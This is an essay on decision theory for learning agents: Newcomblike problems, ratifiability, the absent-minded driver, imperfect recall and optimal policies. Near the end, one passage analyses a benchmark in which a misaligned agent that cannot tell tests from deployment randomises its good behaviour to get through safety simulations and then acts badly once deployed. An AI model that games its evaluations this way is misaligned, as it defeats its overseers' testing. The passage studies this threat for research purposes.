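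In their simplified version, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the second box adds 5. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The expected return of the policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | Qπ of one box | Qπ of both boxes | Return of the policy |
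|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes has a Qπ exactly 5 higher than taking one. The only policy that always chooses the action with the highest Qπ, calculated for that same policy, is therefore to always take both boxes, which earns 5. The best policy always takes one box and earns 10, yet every action it takes is a mistake according to its own Qπ. If we corrected this policy as before, by switching to the action worth 15, the opaque box would be empty.

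The result depends on the predictor anticipating the agent's policy rather than its individual choice. In most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade prediction by randomising. An ordinary MDP can represent that version, according to Bell and colleagues. The agent's choice of boxes is then evidence of what they contain, and with an accurate predictor, taking one box gives a higher average reward. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone who has a program's source code may know its probabilities without knowing how its pseudo-random choices will turn out.

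### What learning agents converge to

Bell and colleagues distinguish two degrees of ratifiability. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it takes only actions with the highest Qπ. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same Qπ, even if some action it never takes has a higher Qπ. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including the policy of always taking one box.

The central theorem of "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" concerns agents that learn action values and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If the agent's estimates become accurate for any policy it converges to, then that policy is strongly ratifiable in the states the agent visits infinitely often. If some action were better than the ones the agent was taking, the agent would eventually estimate its value as higher and switch to it. Q-learning and SARSA both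 meet the accuracy condition if the agent never stops exploring, the learning rates are suitable, and the environment is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in rewards and transitions. In Newcomb's problem, if such an agent converges, it converges to taking both boxes, which is not the optimal policy.

With less exploration, the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. An agent that soon stopped trying the second box could settle on one box and earn 10 because it never learned that taking both would earn 15.

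A continuous Newcomblike decision process always has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learning agent may be unable to reach one. Bell and colleagues show this with Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in 1976. Death will come for a traveller tomorrow, and the traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the traveller stays with probability p and Death matches that probability, the expected return is 20p(1 − p), which is 0 for either pure choice and peaks at 5 when p = ½. Both cities are then worth 5, so the optimal policy is also the only strongly ratifiable one. An epsilon-greedy agent whose exploration rate falls to zero can't converge to it, because it always favours one city.

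Softmax agents, which choose better-looking actions more often without always choosing the best, can choose two actions equally often. They start at a high temperature, where their choices are nearly random, and cool slowly as they learn. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The optimal policy, again the only strongly ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The researchers ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each of many cooling speeds, and the agents converged reliably if the cooling was slow enough.

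Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but an agent close to this policy learns to move away from it. They prove that a slowly cooling softmax agent almost surely never converges to this policy.

A more natural example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. The simulated softmax agents kept changing their policies. Epsilon-greedy agents with ε = 0.01 swung between moves in ever longer cycles, so even the overall share of each move did not appear to settle. Bell and colleagues ran each kind of agent five times and present the failure to converge as a conjecture.

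More can be proved about agents whose policies keep changing but whose actions settle into steady shares. In a problem with a single state, if an agent's exploration dies away, all the actions it keeps taking a positive share of the time must be worth the same amount when the agent always takes them. While the agent is taking any one of these actions, some other action must also look at least as good, or the agent would have no reason to switch. Staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo meet both conditions, since each is worth 0 if the traveller always does it, and the other city is then worth 10.

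### Whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable

Ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory, holds that a rational decision must be ratifiable. Roughly, this means the decision leads only to acts that no alternative would beat in expected utility, given that the agent has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. They report that philosophers still disagree about the requirement, and don't take a side themselves.

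One argument for the requirement is that the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both yields 5 more, so an agent that leaves the 5 behind seems to be acting against its own interests. Death in Damascus also supports the requirement. Whether the traveller decides to stay or flee, the decision gives them a reason to do the opposite, and only choosing each with equal probability gives them no reason to change their mind.

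One objection is that an agent can satisfy the requirement and earn less than it would by violating it. In Newcomb's problem it earns half as much. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which averages −3, the lowest return of any policy. Always playing rock would draw every time and return 0, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock.

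Ratifiability can also be too permissive. Suppose the agent plays a game against an opponent who draws moves from the same policy, and each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always choosing a, which earns 2; always choosing b, which earns 1; and choosing a with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3. Someone who defends ratifiability only as a necessary condition can accept this result and add that the agent should choose the ratifiable policy with the highest return. This addition doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, which has only one ratifiable policy.

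The main question is whether the agent could ever collect the extra 5. Taking both boxes is worth 15 only to an agent whose policy is never to take both. If the agent's policy changes so that it takes both 1% of the time, the predictor fills the opaque box slightly less often, and the agent's return falls from 10 to 9.95. The agent could get 15 through a one-off malfunction, but no policy earns 15 on average. Someone who thinks of a choice as separate from the policy that produces it will still say that the agent in front of the boxes should take both. A designer, however, can give the agent any policy but can't give it a choice that its policy doesn't produce. For the designer, ratifiability is therefore more useful for predicting where a learning agent will end up than as a goal.

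### Training against a moving target

The same gap appears in research on systems that change their own surroundings. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework in which the learner's policy affects the rewards and transitions of its environment. A recommender system, for example, changes who uses it and how they behave. The paper calls a policy performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment that results from using it.

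For a fixed discount factor below 1, stability is nearly the same as strong ratifiability. We can freeze the environment as it is under π and apply the earlier proof. If π takes only its own best actions in every state, it is the best policy for that frozen environment. Stability does not account for how the environment would have been under a different policy.

Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which the trainer finds the best policy for the present environment, deploys it, waits for the environment to change, and trains again. They show that this converges to a stable policy under reasonable assumptions if the objective includes a regulariser, an extra term that makes learning more stable. In Newcomb's problem, the same procedure would find that taking both boxes is the best response when the opaque box is full. The predictor would then leave the opaque box empty, and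 further training would not change the policy.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, observe that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. Their algorithm makes small random changes to the policy in opposite directions and measures each altered policy's return in the environment that policy produces, rather than in a fixed environment. It then moves the policy in the direction that raises the return. In Newcomb's problem, raising p by 0.01 raises the return by 0.05, so this method would keep raising p.

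The algorithm provably gets as close to the optimum as desired, provided that the environment responds smoothly and the regulariser, in this case a bonus for random behaviour, is strong compared with that response. The optimum includes the bonus. In a simulated environment, the algorithm achieved a higher return than repeated retraining, with or without counting the bonus. The number of policies that must be evaluated for the guarantee grows roughly with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation requires the environment to respond to a new policy.

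### Infra-Bayesian agents

Another way to avoid the trap is to give the agent a decision rule that compares policies directly. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possible environments without probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It then judges each policy by its expected return in the worst of those environments.

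The agent stores a finite set of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a weight λ and an offset b, and it gives a policy with return f the value

λE[f] + b

where the expectation is under μ. The agent takes the lowest of these values for each policy on a list of candidates and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected return to b instead of discarding it, so that its later evaluations remain consistent with its original plan. With only one evaluator, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian one, and in four test problems the two made identical choices.

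The worst-case rule matters in an experiment with two slot-machine arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to the world being risky, with Bayesian agents that did.

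| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm that currently looked best. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than the one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

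In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the better policy. They say the agent also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric variant and the game with moves a and b, but give no figures for these games.

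The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, whereas the agents that Bell and colleagues studied had to learn the values of their actions from experience. The worst-case rule did not affect the agent's choices, because no uncertainty about the environment remained. The agent succeeded because it included the predictor's response when it calculated each policy's return. An agent that maximised ordinary expected return over the same policies would have made the same choices.

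## Judging the whole policy instead of its actions

On one view, rationality is a property of an agent's whole policy, judged before the problem begins (ex ante) and over its full course. A policy is rational if no other policy available to the agent has a higher expected return. An action can be rational only as part of such a policy. A designer who can choose the whole policy does not have to decide which of its actions to call mistakes.

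Judging the whole policy matters most for agents that forget, because their best policy can look like a mistake when they act.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver in a bar plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver knows that on reaching one they won't remember whether they have already passed another. They therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits.

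If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p². The expected return is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting earns 0, always continuing earns 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. If p is the probability of continuing at each exit, the derivative of the expected return is 4 − 6p. This is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue two-thirds of the time, which earns 4/3 on average.

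An agent in an ordinary MDP never needs to randomise like this. Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's condition absent-mindedness, which means that the agent can pass through the same information set (a group of situations it can't tell apart) more than once on one path. They prove, following Isbell (1957), that choosing randomly at the moment of acting can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent is absent-minded.

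### Reconsidering at an exit

Suppose the driver follows the plan and arrives at an exit. Out of nine typical trips, three end at the first exit, two at home and four at the motel. These trips include nine visits to the first exit and six to the second, so the driver should be 60% confident of being at the first.

The driver might now ask which probability of continuing would be best from here on. If this is the first exit, the answer is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If this is the second exit, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. The weighted average is

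0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the original p = 2/3. The driver knew all along that they would reach an exit, and their goals haven't changed, yet they seem to have a reason to change the plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 on every trip earns only 1 on average.

The driver could instead treat only the present choice as open and assume that they follow the plan at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first, it leads to the second exit, where the plan is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. Since the two actions tie, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

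Both calculations put the chance of being at the first exit at 60%, but they make different assumptions about what the driver controls. The first assumes that a decision made now also binds the driver at a later exit, although it did not bind them at an earlier one. This is coherent for a driver who reconsiders once, unexpectedly. A driver who reasons this way at every exit has to revise the 60% as well. If they had been continuing with probability 1/3, they would be 75% confident of being at the first exit, and the best new probability of continuing would be 1/2. Only p = 4/9 is left unchanged by this reasoning. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the time-consistent strategy, and it earns about 1.19 per trip, which is less than 4/3.

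A driver who sets p for both exits while at the first has already taken the second into account. If they set p again at the second, they double-count the benefit of exiting there, which makes exiting look better than it is.

### Whether the driver faces a paradox

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ, but deny that this is inconsistent. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what happens there, and the same reasoning would lead to the same action at the other exit. The driver can coordinate the two choices only while planning.

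Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this is a reasonable assumption but not the only one. They find it at least as mysterious that a driver could change their mind now without treating this as evidence about what they will do in identical circumstances later. They also report Joseph Halpern's proposal that the driver replan only on reaching the first exit. This restores p = 2/3, because the driver who replans is then certain of being at the first exit. But Piccione and Rubinstein see no good reason for a driver who has just confirmed the plan to rule out being at the second.

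The tie between the two actions supports judging the policy more than judging its actions. It means that a driver at an exit has no reason to abandon the plan to continue two-thirds of the time. But only the calculation made in the bar gives the driver a reason to choose that plan rather than continuing half the time.

Piccione and Rubinstein also imagine a program that works out the driver's rational policy at each exit, then lets the driver replace the program with another that continues with a stated probability from then on. If the first program continues with probability 2/3, a driver who is 60% confident of being at the first exit expects to gain by switching to 1/3. Only at 4/9 does the driver never have a reason to switch, but this does not make 4/9 the better probability to install. A driver who switches to 1/3 at the first exit follows the new program at both exits and earns 1 on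 average.

### Counting visits or trips

The driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on reaching an exit, although nothing surprising has happened. At the exit they would therefore refuse 4/3 to abandon the trip, an offer they had considered fair an hour before. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) makes the general point that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives. Here, the value rises because the driver averages over visits to exits instead of over trips. Every trip that ends at home or at the motel includes two visits, so it counts twice, while the worthless trips that end at the first exit count once.

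The driver could instead count every trip once and divide its weight equally between its visits to exits. The trip would then be worth 4/3 at the exit too, and the chance of being at the first exit would be 2/3. But with this belief, continuing and exiting are no longer equally good if the driver can change only the present choice. Continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver would always continue and earn 1.

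Piccione and Rubinstein show the danger with a bet. Suppose an agent visits an information set once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each visit, someone offers a bet that pays 1.1 on heads and loses 1 on tails. An agent that counts each course of events once, however many visits it includes, gives heads a probability of 1/2 and accepts every time. It wins 1.1 after heads and loses 2 after tails, an average loss of 0.45. It would have refused if it had realised that accepting once meant accepting at every visit. An agent's beliefs about where it is must therefore be consistent with its assumptions about what it controls.

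Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe two combinations that do fit. The first pairs counting by visits with causal decision theory, which assumes that changing the present action leaves the agent's actions at other visits unchanged. The second pairs counting by trips with evidential decision theory, which treats the change as evidence that the agent does the same at every visit. The driver's plan of 2/3 passes both tests. The driver who switched to 1/3 had mixed the two, counting by visits but assuming that the change would also apply at the next exit.

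### Tests that a poor policy can pass

A policy that passes one of these tests at every information set is an equilibrium of the corresponding kind. Tewolde and colleagues explain that every ex ante optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse. In one of their examples, the expected return is

5lrx + r(1 − x)

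where l and r are the chances of going left and right at one information set, x is the chance of one of two actions at another, and the agent may also go to the centre at the first set.

| Policy | Expected return | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Always centre, x = 1 | 0 | Causal equilibrium only |
| Always right, x = 0 | 1 | Evidential and causal equilibrium |
| Left or right with equal chance, x = 1 | 1.25 | Ex ante optimal |

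The first policy passes because the reward of 5 requires one left turn and one right turn, so no one-off change can earn it. The second passes because improving it requires changes at both information sets, and each test considers only one set at a time. Someone who checked this agent's actions one by one would therefore find nothing wrong with a policy that earned 1, or even 0.

The same can happen without absent-mindedness. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives a game in which choosing the best action at each information set can earn 2, while the best plan earns almost 2.5. The paper reports that the two standards coincide if everything the agent forgets follows from forgetting its own actions. This requires letting the agent revise the rest of its plan as well as its present action. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, forgets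 its first choice before making the second, and earns 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and nothing otherwise. If it plans to go left twice, changing either choice alone reduces its reward from 1 to 0, even though changing both would earn 2.

### Policies without memory

The driver's problem is an extreme case of a common one in reinforcement learning. A memoryless policy chooses actions from the latest observation alone, so it treats all states that look alike the same way. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed that the best randomised memoryless policy can be better than the best deterministic one by any amount. It can also be worse, by any amount, than the best policy for an agent that sees the true state.

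An example with two identical-looking rooms illustrates both points. In the first room, button A earns 1 and moves the agent to the second room, while button B loses 1 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second room, B earns 1 and moves the agent to the first room, while A loses 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and let the agent start in either room with equal probability. Always pressing A earns −9 on average, because the agent gets stuck in the second room. Choosing a button at random with equal probability earns 0 on average, and no memoryless policy does better. An agent that could see which room it was in could earn 10.

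Under Q*, pressing the wrong button has a loss of 2, and the best memoryless policy presses it half the time. The agent can't avoid these losses by always pressing A or always pressing B. Each press has the same expected value for an agent that doesn't know where it is, so the benefit of randomising appears only when we evaluate the whole policy.

Judging the whole policy also has a drawback here, because the rational policy depends on where the agent is likely to start. In an MDP, one policy is optimal from every state, but no memoryless policy is best from both of the two rooms. An agent that always starts in the first room should press A about 53% of the time, and one that always starts in the second should press it about 47% of the time. Singh and colleagues avoid this dependence on the start by ranking policies by average reward per step, which under suitable conditions is the same from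 every starting state.

### The case for judging from the start

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why artificial agents may need to forget, even though computer memory is cheap. Privacy rules may require a driving assistant to judge a person's skill without storing information about that person. Many copies of one program may act without access to what the others have observed. Testers may run an agent in simulation and ensure that it can't remember the test later.

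Tewolde and colleagues argue that, for such agents and for teams with a common goal, the ex ante perspective is more suitable than evaluating actions from the agent's present position. Suppose an agent's policy reaches a certain state with probability ε, and a better action there would gain 1 more unit of reward. Judged from that state, the mistake loses 1 unit, but judged ex ante it lowers expected reward by only ε. A person may care mainly about how things go for them from now on, but Tewolde and colleagues think an artificial agent should optimise its effect on the whole course of events, even if it can control only one decision at a time.

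They add that the ex ante standard has a technical advantage. An agent that evaluates its position in a state the policy never reaches has to form beliefs given an event of probability zero, and there are many ways to do so. The ex ante standard needs no such beliefs because actions in that state don't affect the expected return.

This advantage is also the standard's main weakness. An agent that stops at A loses nothing ex ante by being careless, or even reckless, at B. If a fault or a change in the environment took it to B, the designer would have had no warning from the policy's perfect ex ante score. The argument for the ex ante view is therefore strongest when the designer knows the environment well, including how often each situation will arise.

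### Finding the best policy

For a forgetful agent, the expected return is a polynomial in its action probabilities, as 4p − 3p² is for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected return of some forgetful agent, so finding the best policy is as hard as maximising a polynomial. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given return is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But if the agent remembers everything, one can find its best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the decision tree.

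Causal equilibria are easier to find. The 2023 paper proves that they are exactly the points at which no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the return to first order, which are the points gradient methods search for. Computing them to very high precision is still believed to be hard, but the 2024 paper shows that they can be computed to moderate precision in polynomial time.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first set of benchmarks for these problems and compared algorithms on 61 of them. One group models safety tests in which an agent can't distinguish simulation from deployment. In a simple case, a misaligned agent earns 10 in deployment for an action its testers consider bad and 1 for the action they want. The testers run a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, a second with the same probability.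 An agent that behaves badly in a simulation gets 0 and is never in a position to earn more. If it takes the good action with probability g, its expected return is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The first factor is the policy's chance of reaching deployment. The agent earns 2 by always behaving badly, 1 by always behaving well, and the maximum, 2.43, by behaving well about 55% of the time. The best policy for this agent therefore takes both actions, so it makes no sense to ask which action is rational.

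A gradient method can also fail in this case. If an agent always behaves badly, a single good action gains it 1.6 on average by getting it through one simulation, but loses it 1.8 when it is already deployed. Always behaving badly is therefore a causal equilibrium, and an algorithm that starts close to it will stay there and earn a reward of 2.

On the benchmarks, Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum, finished on only 28% of the problems. It failed beyond about 100,000 nodes in the simulation problems and 20,000 in the others. In the subset that the paper reports in detail, the gradient methods also found an optimal policy wherever Gurobi finished, and they were much faster. Tewolde and colleagues recommend a family of algorithms called regret matching, which adjusts each action's probability according to how much better the agent would have done by choosing it. The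 variant RM⁺ reached the best value found by any method on 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for plain gradient descent. RM⁺ converged on 90% of the problems and plain gradient descent on 72%. A more elaborate gradient method, AMSGrad, converged on 98%, but the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing from 27 different settings.

The results are encouraging for designers, but the theoretical difficulty remains. The same paper constructs a problem in which both families of algorithms settle on a policy worse than the best one by any chosen amount. For large problems, it is often impossible to confirm that an agent has reached the ex ante optimum.

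### One action as evidence, or the whole policy

An agent's choice can be evidence about something it does not control. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter ask what an agent that acts repeatedly should treat as evidence. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from its history and its next action. A policy-evidential agent predicts its next observation from its history and the policy it will follow for all remaining steps. The two are the same when there is only one decision to make.

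Action-evidential and policy-evidential agents choose differently in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of kittens and later makes them ill. The agent may meet a kitten, and before that it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Suppose that 30% of all agents have the parasite, but only 10% of agents whose policy is to leave kittens alone have it. The illness reduces reward by 5, and the doctor's fee reduces it by 1. An action-evidential agent has not yet met a kitten, so it uses the 30% rate, expects to lose 1.5 to the illness and sees the doctor. A policy-evidential agent takes into account that it would leave a kitten alone, so it expects to lose only 0.5 and does not see the doctor.

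Everitt and colleagues find that causal decision theory has only one extension to repeated decisions. Adopting a policy does not remove a parasite, so a causal agent estimates its risk at 30% whether it evaluates a single action or a whole policy, and it sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent's reasoning is sound only if the 10% figure also holds for agents that adopt the policy for this reason. If the figure comes from agents that simply don't like kittens, an agent that likes them but has resolved to leave them alone can't take reassurance from it. The example also shows that the instruction to choose the best policy is ambiguous. It can mean the policy whose adoption would be the best news, or the policy that would do the most good if a designer installed it. In the absent-minded driver problem, adopting a policy reveals no hidden condition, so both meanings lead to the same plan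 in the bar.

### Whether a good plan justifies carrying it out

Philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which the agent remembers everything and can see that it would gain by abandoning its plan. In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon, which would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will have the money hours before you are due to drink, and you may keep it even if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that you probably can't win the prize, because an intention depends on reasons for acting and you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

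Suppose that avoiding the illness is worth $1,000 and that the billionaire can read the agent's policy. A policy of drinking earns $999,000 and a policy of not drinking earns nothing. No policy earns the million without drinking the toxin. As in Newcomb's problem, the best policy is not ratifiable. The driver loses nothing by following the plan at an exit if only the present choice is open, but this agent gives up $1,000 by drinking, since it already has the million.

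David Gauthier held that drinking the toxin is rational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he judged dispositions to choose by whether they maximise utility, and argued that choices expressing a rational disposition are themselves rational. Edward McClennen reached a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices and adopts only plans it expects to carry out, with a resolute agent, which adopts the best plan and then acts on it. In the toxin puzzle, the sophisticated agent gets nothing and the resolute one gets $999,000. McClennen argued on pragmatic grounds that an agent that predictably does worse by its own standards has a poor claim to be rational.

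Derek Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he adapts a case from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him, and he raves at the robber while it lasts. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit sees no reason to call the raving rational too. He calls such cases "rational irrationality".

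Parfit's case refutes the general claim that an act is rational whenever it comes from a state that is useful to be in. It is less damaging to McClennen, because his resolute agent deliberately carries out a plan it still understands, while the drugged man carries out no plan. But McClennen's comparison of earnings shows only that resolute agents earn more. To conclude that drinking is rational in the afternoon, one must already accept that the choice should then be judged by the plan rather than by what the agent can still gain, which Parfit disputes.

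Part of Kavka's puzzle doesn't arise for a trained agent with fixed weights, because the designer can install a policy of drinking and the agent doesn't have to talk itself into the intention. An agent that recalculates the best action at every step still faces the same problem as Kavka's drinker. It would not drink the toxin in the afternoon, the billionaire would foresee this, and the agent would earn nothing. A designer who knows that the agent will face such offers should therefore prefer the fixed policy, even if they agree with Parfit that drinking is irrational.

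Gauthier later gave up part of his view, arguing in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, but carrying out a failed threat does not. Suppose an agent receives 10 if nobody attacks it and 0 if somebody does, and that without a threat an attack is certain. A credible threat of retaliation prevents the attack 90% of the time, and retaliating reduces the agent's reward by 20. The policy of threatening and retaliating has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But when the threat fails, retaliating leaves the agent with −20, instead of the 0 it would have received without the threat, so by Gauthier's later test it should not retaliate. If its opponents can predict this, the threat won't deter them, and the agent receives 0. By the ex ante standard,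 his revision leaves the agent 7 worse off. Its appeal is that it never requires an agent to complete a failed plan when doing so will only cause further harm.

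## When the actions of an optimal policy are themselves optimal

In an ordinary MDP, every action an optimal policy takes in a state it reaches is also optimal in that state. The short proof depends on six assumptions, so at least one of them must fail whenever the best policy includes an action that is not the best one available. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, for example, the best policy includes drinking the toxin, but by the afternoon drinking it is worse than not drinking it.

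### The splicing proof

Suppose that policy π is optimal when judged from the start and that it reaches some history h after t steps with probability p. Suppose also that another continuation, σ, has a higher expected return from h on. Splicing gives a new policy π′ that does exactly what π does, except that it switches to σ after h. The two policies earn the same on every course of events that doesn't pass through h. On those that do, they earn the same until h. Their expected returns J therefore differ only in what follows h:

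J(π′) − J(π) = γᵗ p [V(σ|h) − V(π|h)]

Here V(σ|h) is the expected return under σ from h onward. All three factors on the right are positive, so π′ is better than π. But π is optimal, so no such σ exists.

If π took an action at h with a lower Q* than some other action, σ could do better by taking the other action and continuing optimally. Since no better continuation exists, every action that π takes at h with positive probability has zero loss.

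A variant of the stop-or-go problem shows the effect of splicing. Going on from A now leads to B half the time and otherwise to C, where the agent collects 6. An agent that goes on and is always careless at B has an expected return of 0.5 × 6 = 3. Splicing in care at B adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 and leaves the reward at C unchanged, so the expected return rises to 8.

In an MDP, the identity between regret and losses gives the same result. Losses are never negative, so if they add up to zero, each of them must be zero. The splicing argument is more general, because it also applies to agents that can't see the state and to agents that may use only some policies. It assumes that:

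1. some policy is optimal;
2. the agent reaches the history with positive probability;
3. the spliced policy is one the agent may use;
4. changing what the policy does after the history changes nothing else;
5. continuations rank in the same order from the start as from the history;
6. a gain after the history raises the value of the whole policy.

The fourth assumption fails in Newcomblike problems, where the predictor responds to the change before the agent acts, and the other assumptions fail in more ordinary ways.

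### Which sets of policies allow splicing

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) examine the third assumption in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They describe a policy purely by its behaviour. It produces an action, possibly at random, then receives an observation and becomes a new policy for the remaining steps. Their agent tries to make a success occur at least once, rather than to collect rewards, and it never observes whether it has succeeded.

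McGregor and colleagues call a set of policies closed under splicing if, for any two policies in the set and any history that both could produce, the set also contains the policy that follows the first and switches to the second after that history. They prove a version of Bellman's principle of optimality for every such set. If a policy is the best in the set, then after any history it can produce, its continuation is the best among the continuations of all policies in the set that could have produced that history. The proof splices in a better continuation after a single step, then extends the result to longer histories by induction.

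The set of all policies is closed, and so is the set of deterministic policies. The set of policies that give every action at least some minimum probability is also closed. The agent by the cliff, which has to take some steps at random, is limited to policies of this kind. Its best policy avoids the edge, and remains the best from every square it reaches among policies with the same minimum probabilities.

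Closure under splicing is sufficient for Bellman's principle to hold, but not necessary. For example, the set of policies that make at most one random choice is not closed, because splicing two of them can produce a policy that makes two. McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that the principle still holds for this set, because every problem has an optimal deterministic policy and a deterministic continuation makes no random choices.

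### Updating on a failure that may not have happened

The fifth assumption needs care when the goal is to succeed at least once. Suppose each step brings success with probability 3/4 until the agent takes a wrong action, after which it can never succeed. Action 0 is right until the first success, and action 1 is right from then on. Always taking 0 is the best policy, since it is certain to succeed eventually.

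After one step, the agent doesn't know whether it has succeeded. If it updates only on what it has seen, it assigns probability 3/4 to having already succeeded. From then on, always taking 0 has a 13/16 chance of producing a success, and always taking 1 has a 15/16 chance. Switching to 1 raises the chance only if the agent has already succeeded, in which case a further success is worthless, so the higher chance isn't a reason to switch.

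McGregor and colleagues therefore state their principle for an agent that updates as if it had not yet succeeded. Alternatively, one can redescribe the environment so that it never produces a second success. This leaves every policy's chance of at least one success unchanged and allows ordinary updating to work. An agent that maximises a sum of rewards needs neither correction, because the rewards it has already received add the same amount to the total of every continuation.

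### Too little memory to splice

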